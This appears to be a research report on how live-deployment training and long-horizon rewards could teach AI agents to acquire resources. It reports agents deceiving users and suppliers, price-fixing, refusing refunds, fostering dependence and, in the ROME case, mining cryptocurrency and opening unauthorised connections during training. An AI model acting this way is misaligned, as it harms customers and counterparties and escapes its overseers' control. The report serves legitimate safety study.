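*Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (ZenML, 2025), a summary of a talk among Cursor's staff, lists longer-term signals they considered, including whether users switch to another model or leave the product. It does not indicate that Cursor trained on them. The staff also thought stored memories were hard to train with standard methods, because a memory written in one attempt affects later attempts, and they discussed using fixed rules instead. None of these accounts describes a reward that adds up over a user's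 separate sessions.

Frequent updates make a delayed reward harder to use. Suppose Cursor gave Composer a point whenever a customer renewed after 30 days. With a release every five hours, up to 144 versions would have served that customer, and the model that acted on the first day would have been replaced long before the reward arrived. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from old versions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They still expect feedback loops to become somewhat longer as agents work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but would cover a complete outcome.

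The ride-hailing company Lyft has already used a system that considers later effects when it matches drivers to riders. Behdin and colleagues describe the 2021 system as the first documented one of its kind to keep learning from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available afterwards. The system updates its estimates of later value, so it can credit a match for leaving a driver in a busy area. A well-placed driver is a resource in this report's sense, and Lyft wanted the system to secure it. With the system, drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, worth over $30 million in annual revenue. Learning in deployment can therefore reward an action for improving the system's later position, if the company chooses a method that estimates later value.

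### What Tab's update leaves out

Tab's method illustrates how live training can miss the effect of a model on its users. Let s be the situation that the model meets, P(s) the probability of meeting it, and R(s, a) the reward for action a. Jain's update follows

E[R(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s)]

where E is the average over the situations and actions that occur. This equals the full gradient of the average reward only if P stays fixed when the weights change. If the model's behaviour also shifts which situations arise, the full gradient has another term:

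E[R(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s)] + E[V(s) × ∇log P(s)]

V(s) is the average reward that the model gets in situation s. The added term is positive when a change in the weights makes situations where the model scores well more common. Tab's update omits this term, so a suggestion gets no reward for attracting users whose code is easy to predict. Comparing whole versions of the model by average reward would capture both terms.

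### How selection can reward changing the inputs

Krueger and colleagues studied this gap in 2020, before anyone trained language-model agents on live use in this way. They used the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learner causes in its own inputs. In their main experiments, an inner loop improved each learner's immediate performance, and an outer loop evaluated learners by their results. The outer loop was mainly population-based training, which here replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and then slightly varied settings such as the learning rate.

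In one of their two small tests, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess is zero for both. A guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. The learner can therefore accept about 0.25 more squared error now in exchange for a smaller error later.

In the other test, the prisoner's dilemma against an earlier self, the rewards are as follows:

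| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and learners trained by basic gradient methods almost always did. Most of them also avoided the guess that would hurt their immediate performance in the prediction test. Adding the outer loop often reversed both results, even though the reward stayed the same. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the reversal more common.

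Krueger and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, an outer loop evaluates several rounds together, so it can select directly for the later benefit. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T rounds, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

However, population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected learners by their score in a single round. A learner that has been cooperating for a while gets 0 in each round, and one that has been defecting for a while gets −0.5. The latest score reflects the learner's earlier behaviour, so selecting on that score alone can favour the long-standing cooperator. Repeated comparisons of deployed versions could have the same effect, because a version may score well today if its behaviour last month earned its users' trust.

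The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner acts once in a copy and then moves to the next. A learner that cooperates therefore benefits whichever learner arrives after it, which raises a rival's score and makes the cooperator look worse by comparison. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, except with small populations and very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

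A larger simulation imitated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what appeared at the top. The recommender only had to predict clicks. In 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically dominated. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and it caused less shift below that level.

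Context swapping failed here: it had no clear effect on the shift when combined with population-based training, and mainly hampered learning without such training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different from one another, so swapping puts a recommender suited to one audience in front of another. Real customers differ from the start, so this failure is more relevant to deployed agents than the success in the small tests.

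The simulation is crude, and its designers built in the effect of articles on readers. But it supports a narrower conclusion that even if a company like Cursor scores each reply separately, a model may still gain from changing its users if the company also selects versions by how those users behave. It is unclear how strong this effect would be. A choice between two versions yields at most one bit of information, far less than a weight update based on billions of tokens, and the company would have to repeat the choice many times.

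How a company compares versions also matters. If each user stays with one version for a month, that version benefits from the habits it creates. If the company instead picks a version at random for each request, other versions share that benefit, much as they do with context swapping. Lyft tested its system by alternating between policies in the live service, which would also let each policy use some of the drivers the other had positioned well.

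### A version with language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest language-model experiment to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with other language models that played the users and gave positive or negative feedback, and training made the approved replies more likely.

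Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. For example, when a booking tool returned an error, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, which they couldn't check during the conversation. In another setting, users asked for support with a harmful habit and rated the model's replies higher if it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of these users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while advising everyone else properly. Further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

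In one setting, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. The simulation gave users who tried it a good experience, and they then tended to rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that a language model can learn to influence a user to get better feedback later in the same conversation.

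The experiment didn't test the wider loop, because the researchers generated the starting situations in advance and the model's behaviour in one round didn't affect which users it met in the next. Some of the vulnerable users were written as overdependent on the chatbot, and the model learned to exploit dependence it hadn't created. Testing whether training would also teach it to create dependence would require simulated users who remember earlier conversations and decide whether to come back.

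### Why companies want deployment learning

Companies have good reasons to train on live use despite these risks. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues find the person directing the agent much harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano also says a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then try tricks that earn more reward there.

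The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet only deployment gives a model access to an organisation's unwritten knowledge and reveals the mistakes the model tends to make there.

The essay's main argument is about "grindability", which roughly means how easily a task can be replayed. Training works well in coding partly because a developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same software project and compare what they do. The developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A developer could build a copy of the shop, but couldn't copy an election, a court case or a new business and run it a thousand times. Such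 work may also take months or years to produce a result. On this view, models will have to learn it from small amounts of real experience.

This matters for acquisition because money, trust and access are worth most in activities that nobody can rerun, and without reruns it is hard for training to detect their value. Suppose a behaviour raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, it takes 250,000 outcomes for the standard error to fall to the size of the gain. Tab receives that many requests in about a minute. A company with 10,000 customers who each decide once a year whether to renew would need 25 years to observe that many decisions. Unless the effects on renewal are much larger, live training will learn what users accept on the spot much faster than it learns what keeps them for years.

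Developers can narrow the gap with value estimates or early indicators. Behdin and colleagues suggest that, when rewards arrive too late for ordinary credit assignment, an agent may still learn from differences in the predicted value of the situations it meets. An indicator such as "this customer now relies on the agent every day" would be available within weeks, but training on it would reward dependence even if that was bad for the customer.

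### What holds it back

A model can lose old skills when it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article on the obstacles to continual learning, reports that companies work around this by mixing old data with new, or by training adapters on top of a frozen model. Adapters suit modest changes better than large ones. The article also notes that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist.

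*Learning on the Job* also lists the expense of training equipment and of new evaluations and safety tests for each update. Cursor fits its tests into the five-hour cycle, but the tests it describes check for regressions. Testing whether the code works wouldn't reveal that a new version of the model asks for broader permissions than the last.

Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed model also becomes less safe as the world changes around it. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback model. They would also prefer the agent to decide when and how to update, instead of waiting for engineers to retrain it. People would then lose control over updates, which they can now use to stop a bad habit from spreading. The paper quotes Lyft's engineers, who acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

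Long context may make frequent weight updates less necessary, because a model that could keep six months of work in its context might learn a job without them. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejects this possibility, arguing that a store of text that grows with every user isn't practical and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. Even if long context were enough, it would carry over information about one employer at a time, and it wouldn't by itself reinforce a tendency to acquire resources across all of a model's users.

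### How far it had come by late 2026

By late 2026, Cursor had shown that a company could update a coding agent's weights from live use several times a day. Agents that learned through stored memory were more common in research, but they still learned unevenly. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and one chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations. The best agent finished all five linked assignments in 23.3% of sequences. *Continual Learning Exam* places products such as Codex and Claude Cowork at the lowest of five levels of learning ability, though they show signs of the second, because fixed rules largely determine what they learn from and the agents choose only some of what they keep.

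Forecasts differ on how hard continual learning will be to solve. Transformer reports that Patel, in a June 2025 post, called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" and expected it to persist for at least several years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Two months after Patel's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

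Others doubt that the answer matters much. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform society even without continual learning. Scores on *Continual Learning Exam* suggest that stored memory had not solved the problem by October 2026, but they don't fully test Douglas's prediction because the models' weights stayed frozen.

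Continual learning doesn't have to be fully solved for training to reward resource acquisition. Cursor's method already updates model weights based on users' reactions. A company would only have to extend the reward from one interaction to a customer's whole relationship with the product.

### What an agent could acquire from its users

The gains available in deployment differ from a saved login, because many of them consist in what people or companies do next.

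| Gain | How it could raise later reward | What would have to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | They return more often and check less | A reward across sessions, or a long comparison of versions |
| Wider permissions | Later jobs take fewer steps | A reward across the jobs in which the permission lasts |
| More traffic | More tasks contribute to a total | A total, such as revenue or accepted edits |
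| Continued use of the same model | Its present behaviour affects more tasks | Selection among versions |

Dependence is the hardest of these to judge. A customer may rely on an agent because it does good work, which is a form of reputation and can earn money in a market, or because it has written code that nobody else understands. Cursor measures whether an agent's edits stay in the codebase, and code that people are afraid to change would stay there too. There is no evidence that Composer learned to write such code, and feedback that arrives within an hour would do little to reward it.

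Permissions fit the original definition most closely. If a customer grants a model standing access to its test servers during a small repair, that access works much like the saved login, except that later versions of the model also benefit from it. A reward based on the customer's whole month of work would reinforce the model's request for access.

More traffic raises a model's total successes but not necessarily its average success rate. Suppose 50 users each send a model one easy request and another 50 each send one hard request, and the model succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. It has 70 successes, an average of 70%. If three-quarters of the users with hard requests leave, the average rises to 82% though the model hasn't improved, and the number of successes falls to about 51. Selecting versions by average success would therefore favour driving those users away,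 while selecting by total successes would favour keeping them. Tab's training reward is based on averages, so more traffic alone wouldn't raise it.

Companies have commercial reasons to adjust agents to keep customers. In IBTimes UK's *Advitya Chhabra Is Working on the Problem AI Agents Keep Repeating*, the co-founder of the start-up Proper Motion says that changes based on records of agents' work reduced one client's loss of customers by 12% and raised another's rate of converting free trials to paid contracts by 15%. These are a founder's claims in a flattering profile, and he describes people changing the software around a model as well as the model itself. But if a company fed the same figures back as reward, an agent would get credit for whatever made customers stay.

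Unlike the other gains, keeping the same model in service earns an action no reward in ordinary training. Selection can still favour behaviour that has this effect. If customers complain when a company replaces a version, the company may keep that version longer, along with the habits that made customers attached to it. This can happen even if the model has no goal of staying deployed. Whether a trained model might come to seek influence over its own deployment is a separate question.

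## What money, compute, access and reputation can earn

Standing access to a customer's servers, a month of unspent budget and a good seller rating could each help an agent with later work. They differ in what the agent gives up to get them, how often they help, and how easily the agent can lose them. The table compares them on each term of the break-even condition.

| Asset | Cost to obtain | Gain on later tasks | Survival | Risk of penalty |
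|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Time, or a worse result on the current task | Buys almost anything, but each dollar only once, and a budget may cap the total | High, unless the owner takes it back or somebody tricks the agent out of it | High for money that belongs to others, since owners check balances |
| Compute | A request, a fee or some setting up | Speeds up most tasks, minus the metered charge | Ends with the reservation | Unusual use appears on bills and monitors |
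| Access | Often very little | Large on the same system, none elsewhere | Lasts until someone revokes it | Each unauthorised use may leave a record |
| Reputation | Small sacrifices over many tasks | Better prices, more trust, more work | Lasts as long as the agent's identity does | An agent caught faking it can lose all of it |

The simple model assumed that a resource helps again on every later task. That suits a login or a rating better than money, which is gone once the agent spends it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting or penalties, that a coding agent could acquire one of the following:

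- Earning an extra $30 lowers the chance of passing the current task by five percentage points. Spending it raises the chance on one later task by ten.
- Reserving a server costs five points now and adds five to each later task, but the developer deducts three of those for metered use.
- Saving a login costs two points now and adds 20 to each later task, with a 10% chance before each that somebody has revoked it.
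- Earning a good rating takes extra care that costs two points on the current task and on each of the next four. The rating then adds four points to every task.

| Asset | Payoff over 1 later task | Over 5 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Compute | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Access | +0.16 | +0.72 | +1.56 |
| Reputation | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.54 |

Different numbers would change the ranking, but a longer credit window would still add nothing to the value of money that the agent spends once, and reputation would still need a long window to be worthwhile. Penalties matter most for unauthorised access. If each use of the login carried a 10% chance of losing two points of reward, the expected loss would cancel the gain.

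### A simulated year of selling drinks

An agent that can invest money can use it to earn more, and the best-known test of this is a simulated vending machine. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has AI agents run businesses, introduced it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Early agents often lost track of what they were doing. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and decided to close the business. Believing it had done so, it then complained by email about "unauthorized fees".

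In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. This work takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. According to the agent's prompt, only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

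Stock, cash and supplier relationships carry over from day to day, and the score depends on them. In one competitive game described below, the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and discussed selling them at $2.15. At those prices, $500 buys 333 bottles, which sell for about $717, enough to buy 477 bottles the next time. The money can keep growing this way until the machine has too few customers to buy the extra stock, so a dollar saved in the first week is worth far more than one saved in the last.

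Unsold stock adds nothing to the score when the year ends. A $1.50 bottle is worth buying in the final week only if it has a better than 70% chance of selling at $2.15. An agent that understands how it is scored should therefore stop restocking shortly before the end, as with the search tool.

By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' trend line for the best models over time rises by $822 a month. The leading balance is still well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, a figure cited on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

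Running the model also costs money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees for a simulated year of $810 for Astra and $104 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra, but subtracting the fees would cut the gap to $381. Whether extra compute is worth acquiring can therefore depend on whether the agent has to pay for it.

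All these balances are evaluation scores. The model's weights don't change during the year, so an agent that hoards cash does so because of its prompt and habits from its earlier training. If a developer used the final balance as a training reward, the conditions for learning to acquire resources would be close to ideal, because the money persists, can grow, and counts towards a single score for the whole year.

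Habits that add little income would still be slow to learn. Andon Labs gives Astra's average a margin of ±$1,074. If that is the spread between single runs, a habit worth $100 a year would need about 115 runs before the standard error fell to $100. If it is already the standard error over five runs, the habit would need about 580. At Astra's fees, 115 runs would cost about $93,000 and 580 runs about $470,000.

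Other business simulations use similar scores. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending sites, lists benchmarks for online shops, a supermarket and competing vending machines. It finds that they mainly score the accumulated economic outcome, and points out that it is hard to tell from a final outcome why an agent succeeded. Some newer benchmarks therefore trace gains and losses to individual actions. A developer would need the same information to tell whether an agent profited by choosing stock well or by lying.

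### Real shops and real bank accounts

An agent that sells to real customers can lose money as well as earn it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

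Something similar happened to a machine that Andon Labs helped set up at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. In both shops, the agent's holdings had a low probability of surviving because anyone could ask for them and sometimes get them. An agent that gives away what it has gains little from acquiring more, so better resistance to manipulation would also make acquisition more worthwhile.

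In a second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and software for tracking customers, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Because the company changed several things at once and kept adjusting the setup, the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that customers could still manipulate the agent and that legal problems remained. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) covers the company's real-money trials, from this shop to a marketplace.

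Andon Labs had installed seven real machines, with more than $14,000 in total sales, by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A year after the Anthropic machine opened, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the company's larger ventures have struggled. Its AI-run shop in San Francisco was losing money in September 2026. Its café in Stockholm was still unprofitable after five months, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The café's AI manager had noticed that unsold pastries went to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. Lunchtime customers walked out, and some said they would never come back.

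The largest real-money comparison is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each devised and started five businesses. Every business began with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and no human could help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit after 77 hours.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average result per business |
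|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Astra won without selling anything. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that, according to Andon Labs, Astra had worked out that doing nothing would give the highest profit. Andon Labs thought Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data, but all 15 businesses lost money, so the pessimism was justified over that period. A website or a list of satisfied customers might have earned money in the second month, but after 77 hours it counted only as an expense. Scoring agents on their money at the end of a short period rewards them for holding on to what they already have.

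### Three ways to score a budget

Giving an agent a real budget might seem to give it a motive to gather more. Whether it does depends on the score. Suppose a coding agent has $100 for a client's job that needs $60 of server time. It passes 80% of the time, and the client then pays $90 into the account. The agent could also take on a side job that nobody asked for, which earns $30 but distracts it enough to lower its chance of passing to 75%. (The numbers are invented.)

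| What the agent does | Expected final balance | Expected score for finishing the client's job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | 0 |
| The client's job | $112 | 0.80 |
| The side job | $130 | 0 |
| Both | $137.50 | 0.75 |

A developer who scores the agent on its final balance rewards it for doing both jobs, and rewards the side job alone more than the client's job alone. If the client paid only $70 for a pass, the client's job would lose $4 on average, so an agent that did nothing would score higher than one that did the work it was hired for. Astra's strategy in the 15 businesses was similar.

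If the developer instead scores the finished job and returns all remaining money to the owner, the side job lowers the expected reward by 0.05, so the agent does best by ignoring it. The agent holds a real $100 in both cases, and only the scoring rule differs.

When a score ignores money, a side job that lowers an agent's expected score on its current job by 0.05 isn't worth doing if only that job counts. It can be worth doing if the agent keeps the money and the next job counts towards the same score. If an extra $30 for servers would raise the chance of passing the next job by ten percentage points, the side job changes the expected total score by −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05. An agent can therefore learn to accumulate money under a score that doesn't count it. Returning the money after each job removes the gain.

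Returning unspent money has limits too. If the client's job needed $120 of server time, an agent with $100 would need $20 more to finish it, and a score for finishing would favour getting the $20 somehow. Taking the money without permission would score as well as asking the owner for a larger budget, unless the developer checked how the agent got it. That score wouldn't encourage thrift either. An agent that could raise its chance of passing from 80% to 81% by spending the whole $100 would do so, unless the developer penalised spending.

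Agents in the vending simulations and the 15 businesses were ranked by final balance or profit, and Project Vend told its agent to make a profit. These tests can't show whether agents would also accumulate money under the other two rules. A direct test would give the same models the same shop and the same $500 under each rule, then compare how much they save and how extreme their methods are. If they hoarded money even when the owner took it all back after every task, they would have learned a habit that the current score doesn't explain.

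### Mining on the training servers

Most of these examples involve agents after training, but *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on training an agent called ROME, describes unauthorised resource acquisition during reinforcement learning. The cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by performing calculations.

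The team first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. In one case, it opened a connection from a server to an outside machine, which could have let someone bypass the protection against incoming traffic and control the server remotely. It had also diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining.

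No task prompt asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The report calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. Its account of the incident doesn't compare rewards in episodes with and without mining, so it doesn't show whether mining helped the agent score higher, as "instrumental" could suggest.

Mining may well have been incidental. ROME's programming tasks came with unit tests, which automatically check whether code works, and currency in an outside wallet doesn't help code pass a test. Mining also takes processing power from other work. The violations had no clear pattern over time, whereas behaviour rewarded in training should tend to become more common. The lack of a pattern is only weak evidence, because the firewall may have missed some cases and the team may have changed the setup between runs.

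Training could still have reinforced mining by accident, though only temporarily, as with the pointlessly copied login. The agent may also have imitated text from earlier training, since the internet has many descriptions of people mining on others' servers. Access to the internal network is harder to dismiss, because the agent might have found something there that was useful for a task. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without each behaviour, and check whether the behaviour became more frequent during training.

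Whatever its cause, the incident shows a weakness in relying on resets. The team's software could return a sandbox to its default state, but that wouldn't empty an outside wallet or switch off a machine at the other end of a connection. The agent could have kept these resources after the episode, even though no later reward counted towards acquiring them. The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. The team responded by creating tasks with hidden security traps, and example solutions that avoided them, for later training.

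### When an honest reputation pays

Reputation is the one asset in the comparison that an agent can build by behaving well. Suppose a seller agent on a marketplace can earn an extra $5 by sending a cheaper item than it promised. Half of cheated buyers leave a bad review, and each bad review cuts the profit on every later sale by $1. Cheating once therefore costs the agent an expected 50 cents per later sale, so honesty earns more if more than ten sales remain. The $5 the agent gives up is the price of its reputation, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for the search tool.

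The result depends on the agent keeping the same identity. If it can open a new account for free, it leaves the bad review behind, and cheating is more profitable every time. The result also depends on how many sales remain. Over its last ten sales, the agent no longer gains by being honest, so it earns the most by building a good reputation early and exploiting it at the end. False reviews can bring in the same later profits without honest service, and only the risk of being caught makes them less attractive.

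Repeated dealing also rewards keeping promises that harm other people. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, describes a game in which the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15, and when its rivals agreed, it dropped its price to $2.14.

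If customers buy 100 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and three sellers at the same price share the sales equally, keeping the deal earns each seller $21.67 a day. Undercutting the others earns $64 on the first day, which is $42.33 more. If the others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit, the cheater gives up $21.67 on each later day and is worse off overall after two. An agent that expects the deal to last longer than that would earn more by keeping it, and customers would keep paying the higher price. GPT-5.6 Sol had told the others that they would all sell out in a couple of days, which is close to the point where cheating and keeping the deal earn the same.

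The same relationships can also give an agent power over others. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Supplying a rival reliably is honest trade, but it can also give the supplier control over the rival's prices.

In the newest Vending-Bench 2 results, misconduct is only weakly related to earnings. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made up the number.

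| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion about thirty times |

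Astra got the best result without lying, so lying isn't necessary for a high score. This doesn't show that honesty raised its balance, because Astra may simply be better at running a shop. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. That suggests better behavior could reduce earnings, although the models also differed in other ways.

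Earnings didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of promises a model broke to its rivals either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The agents traded under human pseudonyms that hid which model ran each machine. A model can build a reputation under a pseudonym within one game, but its rivals can't judge it by its behavior in earlier games.

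Some lies clearly brought an immediate gain. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been buying from competitors and placed only one more order, but the claim won it a 40% price cut. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier they were its old distributor's rates. Lies like these work best on a supplier that has no record of the agent's past orders and can't check with its competitors.

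Customers who couldn't retaliate fared badly too. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, and Opus 4.6 listed refusing refunds among its successes at the end of the year. Andon Labs says the day of the week, season, weather and price influence sales, but doesn't mention how the shop has treated earlier customers. The owner of a real café loses a customer by refusing a refund. If the game has no such effect, refusing only saves money, and an agent trained on the final balance would learn to refuse every refund.

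Experimenters could measure this by running the same model in two versions of the simulation, one where suppliers and customers forget every dispute and one where they remember it, tell others and take their business elsewhere. The difference in what a lie earns would show how much a lasting reputation is worth to the agent. Training agents in the first version would give them a reason to deceive that many real markets don't.

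## What an agent learns when acquisition is rewarded

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the vending simulation, with the final balance as its reward, and the agent learns to save cash in the first few weeks. It may have learned something about vending machines, or it may now begin every job by gathering whatever it can. The case for expecting the wider lesson has four premises:

1. In some training environments, acquiring resources raises the reward that training credits to the agent.
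2. The agent tries this often enough, and gains enough from it, for training to reinforce it.
3. The same thing happens across many kinds of task.
4. The behaviour then carries over to settings where nobody meant to encourage it.

Each premise could be false. If each had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

### Why training might reinforce acquisition

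Extra options can't hurt an agent that chooses perfectly, provided it keeps all its old options and loses nothing else by gaining the new ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the best expected result within the agent's reach cannot get worse under that condition. Real acquisition rarely meets the condition, because it takes time and people respond to it. For example, an owner who finds an unexplained server on the bill may cut the agent's permissions.

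This is a serious objection to the idea that acquisition raises reward in general, but the argument depends only on acquisition raising reward in some environments that developers use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, treats the central question as how far developers train on tasks long enough to create an incentive for resource acquisition and power-seeking. His earlier personal estimate put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20% to 25%, and it depends on developers doing enough of that training.

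Even where acquiring resources would raise the reward, training can reinforce it only if the agent tries it, and noise can hide a small gain for a long time. Still, in the four "vulnerability games" described in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models often learned to exploit built-in loopholes without being told to. These loopholes included a measure that only approximated the real aim and a chance to tamper with the reward. But a loophole that raises the score in the same game is much easier to discover than the benefit of acquiring a server that helps ten tasks later.

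An agent that already aims for reward could learn to acquire resources with far less trial and error. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that such an agent mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward, and can then work out how to get it. If it reads in its instructions that one score will cover the next 50 tasks, it may see immediately that a search tool is worth building. The earlier noise calculations assumed that the agent learns the tool's value only from its own scores, so they would overstate how much experience this agent needs.

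The third premise looks doubtful because acquisition doesn't help everywhere. Suppose it adds 0.05 to the reward in a fifth of a developer's environments and subtracts 0.02 in the rest. Averaged across all the environments, an agent that always acquires loses 0.006, while one that acquires only where it helps gains 0.01. Varied training would therefore discourage indiscriminate acquisition.

Training that rewards acquisition could also reinforce a general tendency to check whether there is anything worth acquiring. Saving logins in one environment and reserving servers in another are different habits, but both could begin with the same search for things that will be useful later. Mallen notes, in work on what training favours, that a widely applicable pattern of thought is reinforced in more circumstances than a narrow one. If ten environments each reinforced their own habit 100 times, the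 search they share could be reinforced up to 1,000 times. This would probably produce an agent that acquires selectively, which may be harder to catch than one that hoards all the time.

### Whether the behaviour spreads

Current models rarely gather more than they need. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had language models administer a realistic Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition. After using human labels to correct the automated judge, they estimated that models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases. When the prompt explicitly asked for power-seeking, the test detected it every time, so the low rates aren't simply due to missed cases. Other faults, such as gaming the specification and resisting changes to a goal, were more common.

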